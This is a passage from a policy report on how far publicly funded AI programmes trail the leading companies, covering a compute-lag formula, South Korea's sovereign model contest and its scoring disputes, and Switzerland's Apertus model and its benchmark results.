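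Nobody outside the leading companies knows how long their methods take to spread, so this delay, d, is the least certain number in the model. The companies have good reason to lengthen it. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish calling the causes of Anthropic's speed-up "commercially sensitive".

There is also evidence that followers need less compute than the sixfold rate implies. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. If a follower with R = 100 could make full use of methods improving that fast, it would lag by only 10 to 13 months.

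The high estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute for the capability they got. Almost any later model would look efficient by comparison. The range therefore better indicates how fast a follower can match an inefficient leader than how fast it can match Anthropic.

### Public machines and private fleets

Governments once owned the largest AI machines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the public sector's share of the combined computing performance of 500 systems fell from about 60 per cent in 2019 to about 15 per cent in 2025. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. By the formula, that difference alone adds 1.3 months to a public developer's lag every year. The data cover only 10 to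 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and companies disclose less than governments, so the real shift away from public ownership is probably larger.

The table below compares some public and state-backed machines with OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversions to H100s are approximate. The last column applies the formula, assuming that methods arrive six months late and that one team has the whole machine for the same share of time as OpenAI devotes to training.

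| Machine | H100-equivalents | OpenAI's advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned EU "gigafactory", 100,000 chips | 230,000 | 7-fold | 11 months |
| First phase of Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, 18,000 chips | 45,000 | 38-fold | 17 months |
| El Capitan, the largest known public machine in March 2025 | 44,000 | 39-fold | 17 months |

These lags are underestimates, because public machines usually serve many users. A team with a tenth of a gigafactory would be about 20 months behind. The leaders also keep growing while the planned machines are being built. If a gigafactory took two years to complete and OpenAI's computing power kept quadrupling every year, OpenAI's advantage would grow from 7-fold to about 120-fold. Fitting the newest chips at the end of construction might reduce that to about 50-fold.

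Spending shows a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Chatham House, a London think tank, puts India's sovereign AI strategy at $1.25 billion, less than two weeks of Anthropic's spending at that quarter's rate. Chatham House also puts the European Union's €20 billion investment in computing infrastructure at about 5 per cent of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The Gulf states are the main exception. Saudi Arabia plans to invest more than $100 billion through HUMAIN, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

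Followers also buy from a market that the leaders and their suppliers dominate. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, so programmes that rented chips got less computing power for the same money.

The formula doesn't fit China very well, and China is its best test. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. That is less than OpenAI had, and many Chinese developers share it. Under the formula, a developer needs at least a fifth of the leader's compute to stay six months behind. If OpenAI is the leader, that is about a third of China's total. Moonshot and Zhipu almost certainly don't own that much, yet their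 models have been about six months behind. The two companies may rent chips abroad, learn methods quickly or train on the outputs of American models. Chinese developers may also concentrate their chips on training, while OpenAI uses many of its own to serve customers.

### What the formula leaves out

A company's total computing power is a poor measure of how much it uses for training. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. The leading companies use the rest of their chips to run experiments and serve customers. A public laboratory with few customers can devote a larger share of its computing power to training, so comparing totals may exaggerate its disadvantage.

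Comparing final training runs has the opposite problem, because a follower that matched the leader's final run could still have used far less compute overall. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. Epoch AI points out that developers now also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data and distil models, and that official counts often leave this out.

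The lag also depends on which leader's run the follower is trying to match. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. A programme that could use 5 × 10^24 operations would have a hundredth of that compute, but more than a twentieth of what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. By the formula, the lag would be 21 months in the first comparison and less than 15 in the second. Anthropic's methods may be harder to obtain, however, which would lengthen the second lag.

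Running the model costs money too. Reasoning models do better when they use more compute on each answer, so a country could train a model as good as the leaders' and still get worse results because it couldn't afford to run it for as long.

The formula also ignores the link between compute and new methods, which Whitfill and colleagues include in their forecasts. Because of that link, a follower with a hundredth of the compute can do much less research of its own and depends more on what others publish or leak.

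Some methods also help less at small scale, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues about the Transformer. Suppose each year's new methods make the leaders six times as efficient but the follower only three times. The follower's disadvantage in effective compute then doubles every year, and its lag grows by 2.6 months a year even though its computing budget grows as fast as the leaders'.

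A shortage of talent or data can limit a country as much as a shortage of computing power. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that money alone doesn't buy the know-how the leading laboratories have built up. Chatham House gives DeepMind as an example of how hard talent is to keep. Google bought the British company for around $500 million in 2014, and a steady stream of AI researchers then left for the United States. A country short of experienced researchers may not get a competitive model from its chips, and extra chips won't help much if it lacks good training data.

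Finally, the formula assumes that the follower trains from scratch. Starting from an open-weight model gives it the benefit of someone else's compute.

### Whether cheaper training lets followers catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that efficiency gains help large developers as well as small ones. They distinguished an "access effect", which lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", which raises the performance a given budget can buy. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021 almost anyone could afford to train that classifier, but someone with $1,000 could train a much more accurate one.

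The formula leads to the same conclusion. If everyone gets the new methods at the same time, a follower reaches each level sooner, but so do the leaders, and the follower still gets there after them. Pilz, Heim and Brown expected the leaders to extend their advantage by spending more and keeping their methods secret.

Events since 2023 mostly support them. Open-weight developers have kept matching the frontier's earlier performance within months, while the leaders have stayed ahead. Secrecy has increased, and the leaders' spending has risen much faster than the paper suggested. It cited an estimate that their investment in training compute doubled every two years, but growth of 3.5-fold a year amounts to 12-fold over two years. Yet the leaders' advantage over the best Chinese developers, measured in months, hasn't clearly grown, so cheaper training, or access to the leaders' published work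 and outputs, must have offset much of that extra spending.

Pilz, Heim and Brown described one way for followers to catch up. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, everyone else can eventually reach it on a fixed budget.

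### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, made a much stronger claim: that diminishing returns will bring small developers close to the leaders in general. They started from a published formula for how pre-training loss falls as a developer uses more compute, C:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above that floor, so it lowers the loss by less than the one before.

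They then compared a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with a leader that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). The gap in loss grows for a few years and then shrinks, because the leader runs out of loss to remove while the meek developer keeps improving. Applying this report's measure of lag to their assumptions gives a very different picture:

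| Years since they were equal | Gap in loss | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 (largest gap in loss) | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The meek developer almost catches up in loss, but its lag grows by almost six months every year. Convergence therefore depends on small differences in loss being unimportant.

Recent disclosures suggest that loss is a poor guide to capability. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different scores. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss figures OpenAI had already published barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over roughly the same period, the top ECI score rose by 29 points. A follower could have matched OpenAI's pre-training throughout and still ended up far behind, because OpenAI was making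 its gains in post-training.

Loss also began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, so the leaders could still improve their models through pre-training. OpenAI's data have weaknesses, including a small test set and possible distortion from a change in how its models split text into tokens. But an error in the loss figures wouldn't account for the rise in capability.

Gundlach and colleagues anticipated part of this. They were uncertain whether their model would hold for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let models learn things that aren't in human text. They also calculated that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with several steps, where small differences in reliability compound, and this matters a great deal for an agent working for hours.

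Their evidence from actual models was mixed. The best models at a fixed, low price per token had been catching up with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But when they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small and large models was steady or growing. The first result concerns the cost of using a good model, so it is encouraging for a ministry that wants to run one but is little evidence of whether the ministry could train one. Because MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, it also can't show whether the best models are still extending their lead beyond that level.

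A fixed computing budget should eventually be enough for tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as routine translation. It is unlikely to be enough where success means beating an opponent, as in cyber defence or financial trading. Both papers make an exception for such contests because even a small advantage can decide who wins.

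## South Korea's attempt to reach 95 per cent of the frontier

South Korea has run the clearest public test of whether a follower can keep pace, because its government announced a numerical target and then had to judge models in stages. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest to develop home-grown foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The target was less strict than it sounds, because a 5 per cent shortfall can mean a lag of days or of more than a year, depending on the scale used to measure performance.

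### The rules and the first round

The ministry picked five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until two were left. Every team had to train its model from scratch. In each round a team could earn up to 40 points on benchmarks, 35 from a panel of experts and 25 from users.

The state also lent the teams chips: about 768 Nvidia B200s in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half, according to the Korea Times. These numbers seem to be per team. The ministry put six months' rent for the second-half chips at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). That is roughly $7 per chip per hour if each team has 1,000 chips, but an implausible $20 if three teams share them.

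Even 1,000 B200s are equivalent to only about 2,300 H100s, while OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The lag formula implies that a team with so little compute would trail the leaders by about 28 months, even if it learned every new method within six months.

LG AI Research led all three scoring categories in the first round, in January 2026. Its model, K-EXAONE, scored 32 on the AAII, the highest score of any Korean model and the seventh highest among open-weight models worldwide (The Korea Times, 2026).

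The ministry eliminated NC AI and, to widespread surprise, Naver Cloud, which belongs to the country's dominant internet company. Naver's model had met the performance standard, but the ministry decided that it broke the from-scratch rule by using pre-trained vision and audio encoders with links to Chinese organisations. These encoders turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process. The commentator Yoo Choon-sik asked in The Korea Herald what "sovereign AI" could mean when nobody builds a serious system in isolation, and called for clearer rules. Yoo still defended the project, arguing that companies building on foreign models depend on someone else's licence terms.

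With only three teams left, the ministry held an extra selection for a fourth place, which drew complaints that it had changed its own rules. Motif Technologies, a startup with a small research staff, won the place.

### The August scores

For the second round, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to test the new models. Kim (2026) reported the results in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*. The world's leading model scored 63.

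| Team | Model | AAII | Share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 75% |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 59% |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 56% |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 49% |

These were respectable scores for teams with so few chips. All four models beat the main European and Canadian ones, according to OhmyNews, and Motif 3 was the best from outside the United States and China. SK Telecom's model also reached the gold-medal standard on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But 95 per cent of the leader's score would have been 60, and even Motif 3 fell 13 points short.

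LG had gone from first to last, although K-EXAONE 2.0, at 750 billion parameters, was more than three times the size of its predecessor. According to 박 (2026) in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출*, LG's Lim Woo-hyung said the modest gain was a necessary step towards frontier-scale models. That may be true, since a team has to learn to train very large models before it can train them well. But a developer can then spend a whole round of a six-month contest on work that barely raises its scores.

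### Whether the gap narrowed

The ministry pointed out that the best Korean model had been 19 points behind the leader in January and was 16 behind in August. Artificial Analysis had changed the index between those dates. The January scores came from version 4.0, and a chart in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2 leading that version with 51. The August scores came from version 4.1.1, and Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.

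| | January, v4.0 | August, v4.1.1 | December, v5.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 51 | 63 | 66 |
| Best Korean model listed | 32 (LG) | 47 (Motif) | 14 (Upstage) |
| Gap in points | 19 | 16 | 52 |
| Korean share of the leader's score | 63% | 75% | 21% |
| Score needed for 95% | 48 | 60 | 63 |

Gaps measured on different versions can't be meaningfully compared, but the ministry's claim can be checked using scores from a single version. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2* gives LG's January model a score of 22 on version 4.1.1, ten points lower than on version 4.0. The best Korean score on version 4.1.1 therefore rose by 25 points in about seven months. The gap narrowed if the leading score rose by less than that, which it did if GPT-5.2 scored more than 38 on version 4.1.1. GPT-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.0, so it probably passed 38, and Korea most likely narrowed the gap.

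It gained that ground almost entirely through Motif. Upstage, the best of the teams that stayed in the contest, was 26 points behind the leader. Even if the ministry's figures are accurate, a Korean model would need another two and a half years to come within 5 per cent of the frontier if the gap kept closing by 3 points every seven months.

The December column comes from ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能*, which relays a report by the Korean outlet The Elec. Much of the steep fall since August comes from the new tests. SK Telecom's A.X K2 went from 35 to 9. Motif 3 wasn't on the new list, so 14 may understate the best Korean model. Still, the leader scored about as well on the new tests, many of them private, as on the old ones, while the Korean models did badly. Their August scores therefore seem to have overstated how well they handle unfamiliar work.

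### Why the top-scoring team went out

On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. The AAII counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a government agency's test made up the other 15. Motif objected that its 16-point AAII lead over LG had shrunk to about 4 points in the ministry's scoring (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Dividing each AAII score by four would produce this result, but it treats 100 as full marks, and the best model in the world had 63. If a score of 63 had earned full marks, Motif's lead would have been worth 6.3 points.

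This could have changed the outcome, because the totals were close. SK Telecom finished with 70.6 points and Upstage with 69.9, as 이 (2026) reported in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다*. These totals and the ministry's published averages for each category imply that Motif scored between 65 and 68. The experts' marks for the four teams differed by at most 2.4 points and the users' by at most 5.

Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had outstanding technology but had rated lower for usability and practical application. The ministry credited LG with reliability and risk management, SK Telecom with large commercial deployments, and Upstage with putting its model into the web portal Daum and running it on Korean-made chips. The ministry had raised usability from 10 points to 15 in the experts' marks, and said the companies had agreed. Some people suspected that teams had tuned their models to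 the benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation.

Motif said it wanted transparency rather than reinstatement, and asked for detailed scores, the experts' reasons and an answer on whether users knew which company's model they were rating. The ministry dismissed the objection in September and said it would explain its specific reasons later, according to ZDNet Korea.

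The ministry had reason to look beyond the AAII. The index has no test of Korean, as Money Today (2026) noted, and a model for Korean offices has to be good at Korean. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, quoted in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게*, would give such an index no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the marks, so that public money isn't spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. The ministry's 25 per cent was within that range. But Lee also wanted usability measured with reproducible figures, such as response times and running costs, instead of impressions. On that point Motif's complaint looks fair, because the contest had dropped the model that came closest to its target of 95 per cent of the frontier, for reasons that outsiders couldn't check.

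### A bigger programme with a different target

The ministry had already been reviewing the project since April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Ryu told ZDNet Korea. The companies and experts it consulted agreed that competition had reached a new level, and the ministry concluded that the existing project was too small to be an adequate response. In August Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, questioned whether a contest designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI was changing every three to six months.

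Ryu said that the government had described the project from the start as a game with a "moving target". A target set as a share of the frontier moves as the frontier advances, but the computing power in the plan was fixed. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was unimpressed by the ministry's explanation. He replied that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

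In October Ryu presented a separate frontier programme, which Nam (2026) describes in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The state will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, so that the public gets part of any profit, and companies will have to match the investment. About 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Another 800 billion won is for training data, about a trillion high-quality tokens according to 서 (2026) in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*. The programme is due to start in March 2027.

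Ryu called this a higher goal, but the programme's stated rivals are now the leading Chinese open-weight models. When version 5 of the AAII came out in October, the best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about four-fifths as high as the leading model. A Korean model with the same score would have met the new goal despite falling well short of the old 95 per cent target.

If each Vera Rubin chip is worth five H100s, a single developer with all 10,000 would have about 22 times as much compute as a team has now. That would shorten the lag by about a year, according to the lag formula. The gain would not last without further purchases, because the leaders' compute keeps growing. Pooling the chips matters as much as buying them, but the programme's structure is still undecided. The ministry has considered a special-purpose company but has not chosen its members.

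The original contest continues alongside the frontier programme. Its third round runs until the end of January, and the ministry expects to name the two finalists in mid-February. Each finalist is due to get 1,000 chips through 2027 and can either join the frontier programme or adapt its models for particular industries.

### Arguments over the two programmes

Bae argues for keeping both because factories and ministries don't always need a huge frontier model, and often do better with one chosen for cost, speed and security. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University agrees that the country needs several kinds of model, but warns against paying twice for the same data and suggests upgrading existing models instead of starting again. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the older project has a future. Lee told The Korea Times (*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign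 model project*) that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably use its model and ignore the others.

Lee's objection is strongest if the frontier model is cheap to run. If it isn't, Bae's argument holds, and a ministry may sensibly choose a smaller model for routine work. Neither argument helps defend the 95 per cent target, which concerned the world's best models rather than the most economical ones.

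The companies' complaint is more practical. 유 (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직*, criticised the government in October for committing the money before setting out how it would choose companies or what they would get. Parliament still approved the 2027 budget on 2 December, including 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026).

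### New claims at the end of 2026

LG released K-EXAONE 2.5 in November and reported that its performance across 24 benchmarks had improved by more than 70 per cent in eight weeks. Its score on AutomationBench, a test of office automation, rose from 16.9 to 74.6. That put it level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is only DeepSeek's lightweight model, and it trailed GLM-5.3 on three of the four agent tests that LG published. LG ran the tests itself. Such a large jump on one benchmark suggests that LG trained the model heavily on that kind of task. This may make the model more useful in an office, but the jump is weak evidence of a general advance. The company aims to finish a model with "frontier-level performance" by January, in time for the third round.

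On 15 December, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to launch free public AI services built mainly on Korean models, and Bae told the cabinet that these had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign ones, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). But on the current AAII, SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 14 per cent of the leading model's score, and KT's newest model has 17 per cent.

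The two figures could both be true. A chatbot that can fill in a Korean government form may serve most people nearly as well as a much stronger model, and the rules also allow limited use of foreign models. But the government hasn't said which services it compared, which tests it used, or how much of the work the foreign models did. An industry source quoted by The Elec asked it to publish all three.

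## What other publicly funded programmes have built

South Korea is one of 67 countries in the Sovereign AI Index, which CNAS updated in August 2026. These countries account for 90 per cent of the world's economic output outside the United States and China. The index listed one project in January 2023 and now lists 184, including 41 from the first half of 2026.

Few of these countries have a model to compare with frontier models. Four in ten back only one project. Infrastructure accounted for 80 per cent of new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 per cent in the previous half-year. CNAS found that only a handful of governments, including those of India, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, had working programmes for computing power, models and data.

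About 40 per cent of model projects now train their models from scratch, the highest share so far, and the number of models trained this way has roughly doubled every year. CNAS attributes this to fear of losing access to foreign providers. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, though Kimi K3 probably uses only some of them for each token.

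Projects that adapt a foreign model mostly choose an American one, usually Meta's Llama. But teams in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates now build on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan with its national model. A government that switches from Llama to Qwen still depends on a foreign country, China instead of the United States.

### How Switzerland trained Apertus

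Switzerland's Apertus shows most clearly what a public team can do, because its developers published their data, code and computing needs along with the weights. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built it with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it non-English.

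Training the larger version took an estimated 6.74 × 10^24 operations. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a similar figure, 6.3 × 10^24. Both are about two-thirds of the rough figure of 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier.

The team used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, and the main run took about 6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $12 million, not counting staff, experiments and failed runs. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than three hours, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

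Each chip processed 723 tokens a second when 4,096 of them worked together. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens take 59 days, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is realistic once overheads are included. They dealt with a fault in Nvidia's driver that slowed the machine unpredictably, a Linux bug that crashed parts of it, and mismatched versions of the networking software. Apertus was the biggest job Alps had ever run, so some of these problems were part of learning to train a large model, and the next one should go more smoothly.

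### How Apertus compares with other public models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ran Apertus and other open models through the same tests, which is a fairer comparison than using each developer's own reported scores. Each score below is an average over several benchmarks. Llama 3.3, which isn't publicly funded, shows what a company was already giving away nine months before Apertus came out.

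| Model | Where from | Knowledge and common sense | Coding and maths | Reasoning and following instructions | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 68.4 | 74.3 | 83.8 | 69.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | United States | 68.0 | 56.7 | 75.1 | 58.1 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 63.4 | 54.4 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Apertus 8B | Switzerland | 58.8 | 44.2 | 56.0 | 58.6 |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | Europe | 58.3 | 53.0 | 58.8 | 57.0 |
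| K2-Chat 65B | UAE and United States | 56.8 | 59.5 | 53.9 | 56.3 |
| ALLaM 7B | Saudi Arabia | 53.7 | 38.5 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 52.0 | 19.4 | 37.7 | 52.8 |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 48.9 | 27.7 | 35.7 | 49.7 |
| Minerva 7B | Italy | 40.8 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 39.1 |

Apertus 70B has the best cultural score of the public models, but Llama 3.3, which is the same size, scores 8 points higher on culture and about 20 points higher in coding, maths and reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, Apertus scored 30.6 per cent and Llama 59.6, where guessing would score 25. The Apertus team chose the tests and might have favoured those that suited its model, but it also set aside six benchmarks that it never used during development. The models ranked in the same order on those, with Llama at 65.8, OLMo 2 at 58.3 and Apertus at 51.4.

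Missing training stages explain part of the gap. Unlike most of the other models, the first Apertus had not been through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which improves maths and coding. Size made little difference to cultural knowledge, where the 70-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion one by only 3 points. Before post-training, the smaller version did slightly better on questions about Switzerland.

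### How far behind the frontier Apertus was

These tests included no frontier models, so they can't show how far Apertus lags behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* can't show this either, because it has no score for the model on version 5 of the AAII. According to heise online's *Apertus*, the developers put the model at about the level of Llama 3. Before post-training, Apertus 70B did score between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

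Federico Magnolfi works at Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds products on Apertus. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, he estimates that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Two years before that release, the best American model was GPT-4, which was already six months old. If Apertus was about as good as GPT-4, it reached that level 30 months after the frontier did.

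The lag formula gives a somewhat shorter figure. Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, came out the same summer and used about 74 times as much compute as Apertus. The formula gives a lag of 20 months if the Swiss team learned new methods six months late, and 23 months if it learned them a year late. The lack of reinforcement learning could account for the difference, since the leading companies were making much of their progress with it.

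### Europe, India, the Gulf and the United States

Several European teams have trained models smaller than Apertus 70B. The strongest in the table is EuroLLM, which a consortium built with EU support. Its developers measured an MMLU score of 69.8 per cent for the finished 22-billion-parameter model and 67.9 per cent for Apertus 70B. The Spanish, German and Italian models, which have 7 billion parameters each, score below Apertus 8B in every column.

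The EU's planned gigafactories would remove the shortage of chips, at least for one team at a time. A site with 100,000 new chips would have about 56 times the computing power that Apertus used, enough to repeat the 90-day run in less than two days. Until then, public researchers have to share machines that are already busy. In Blick's *Schweiz lanciert neue Apertus-Version im Frühling*, CSCS director Thomas Schulthess warns that both Alps and Jupiter, Europe's new supercomputer in Germany, are reaching their limits. He wants Switzerland to work with other countries and to treat training data as a global public good, as researchers already do with climate data.

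India has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, it presented Param2, from the university-led consortium BharatGen, and models from the startup Sarvam AI. Indian models post their best results on saturated benchmarks, so those results can't be used to estimate how many months the models lag behind the frontier. At the price assumed above, India's $1.25 billion strategy would pay for about a hundred training runs of Apertus's size, though the money also has to cover much else.

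The United Arab Emirates trains its own models and adapts foreign ones. Abu Dhabi's AI university developed K2-Chat with American partners. It has the highest coding and maths score of any public model in the table, although it is more than a year older than Apertus.

The strongest public competitor to Apertus is OLMo, a family of models from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle that receives some US federal research money. Ai2 publishes the models' data and code as well as their weights. OLMo 2 has fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus 70B but outperforms it in every area except cultural knowledge. A later version, Olmo 3.1, scored 80.1 per cent on MMLU in the EuroLLM team's tests, 12 points more than Apertus.

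Apertus's weaknesses are commonly explained by its openness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national programme that has built on Apertus, told Swissinfo that being truly open source rules out some data and so lowers performance. OLMo's results suggest that publishing the data isn't the main handicap. The Swiss team also applied unusually strict rules about which data it could use and spent much of its training on languages that count for little in English-language tests, and either choice could have lowered its scores.

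### Local languages

Apertus's clearest success is in Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages, which has six written varieties. Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation.

| Translation | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun (the standard form) to German | 41.3 | 44.7 | 35.6 |
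| Sutsilvan (a regional variety) to German | 20.3 | 27.9 | 16.0 |
| German to Sutsilvan | 7.3 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

Even the small Apertus model beats a Llama model with almost nine times as many parameters. The low scores in the last row suggest that none of the models writes Sutsilvan well, although a good translation also scores lower on BLEU if its wording differs from the reference.

A model that handles a country's languages well may still do worse than others on questions about the country. The Swiss team wrote its own set of questions about Switzerland in English and the four national languages. Apertus 70B scored 67.2 per cent, behind Llama 3.3 at 74.3 and Google's Gemma 3 at 71.0, even though Gemma has only 27 billion parameters. A stronger general model has an advantage on these questions because it can learn facts about Switzerland from text in any language, but it needs Romansh text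 to learn Romansh.

Results are similar on tests in many languages. INCLUDE covers regional knowledge in 44 languages, and Llama 3.3 scored 72 per cent on it to Apertus's 58. On an extension covering 45 more languages, Llama scored 46 per cent and Apertus 42. The gap narrowed partly because both models did worse, but if guessing scores 25 per cent, Apertus's margin over chance was 71 per cent of Llama's on the first test and 80 per cent on the extension. Apertus also scored highest of all the models on a common-sense test in 31 languages, a point and a half above Llama.

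General models from 2024 and 2025 were therefore already ahead on local knowledge, though not on Romansh. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus only with open models, so it is unclear whether today's frontier models translate Romansh better. A frontier model trained on far more data might well have caught up.

The Swiss digital agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, which answers questions about the city of Zurich in German, a language with plenty of training text. Liip had the new Apertus 1.5 running on the service's open-source version within a day of the model's release, but the main service uses GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5*. Liip's Josef Kruckenberg told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.5 gives more useful answers than its predecessor and more readily indicates when it lacks information. It still falls behind on Liip's top priority, faithfulness, which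 is how far the sources support every part of an answer. Some errors came from the surrounding software. Apertus gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population partly because the search system had supplied an outdated page.

### Confidential documents

Ticino's translation tool is the best-known use of Apertus. The canton's staff may use online translators such as DeepL, but they have to remove personal details from sensitive documents by hand first. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how Artificialy adapted the 8-billion-parameter Apertus to run in the canton's own data centre, and gives the company's test results:

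| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, adapted for translation | 94% |
| Apertus 70B | 92% |
| Llama Scout | 91.4% |
| Apertus 8B, before adaptation | 90% |

The adapted Apertus beats Meta's Llama Scout here, as CNAS reports, but Artificialy gives no score for an adapted Scout. Without adaptation, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored slightly higher than Scout and the 8-billion-parameter one slightly lower. Artificialy also sells the tool, so an independent test would be more convincing. The result still shows that a small model can do this job well, which matters to an office that has to buy the chips. About 100 employees were due to try the tool before a wider launch.

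However, keeping documents in the building doesn't require a national model. The earlier version of Artificialy's tool ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from France's Mistral, and any other model with downloadable weights could replace it. Woodward and Rogoyski think control over where a model runs and what happens to the data is realistic even for countries that could never train at the leaders' pace. Rudi Belotti, who heads user support at the canton's computing centre, said an important reason for switching to Apertus was that the origin of its training data is known. Mistral hasn't published Mixtral's training data.

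### Openness of the training data

Apertus's data rules are stricter than publication alone requires. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated programs should not visit. The Swiss team checked these files in January 2025 and removed the pages of owners who had opted out, even from web data that others had collected years earlier, before the owners objected.

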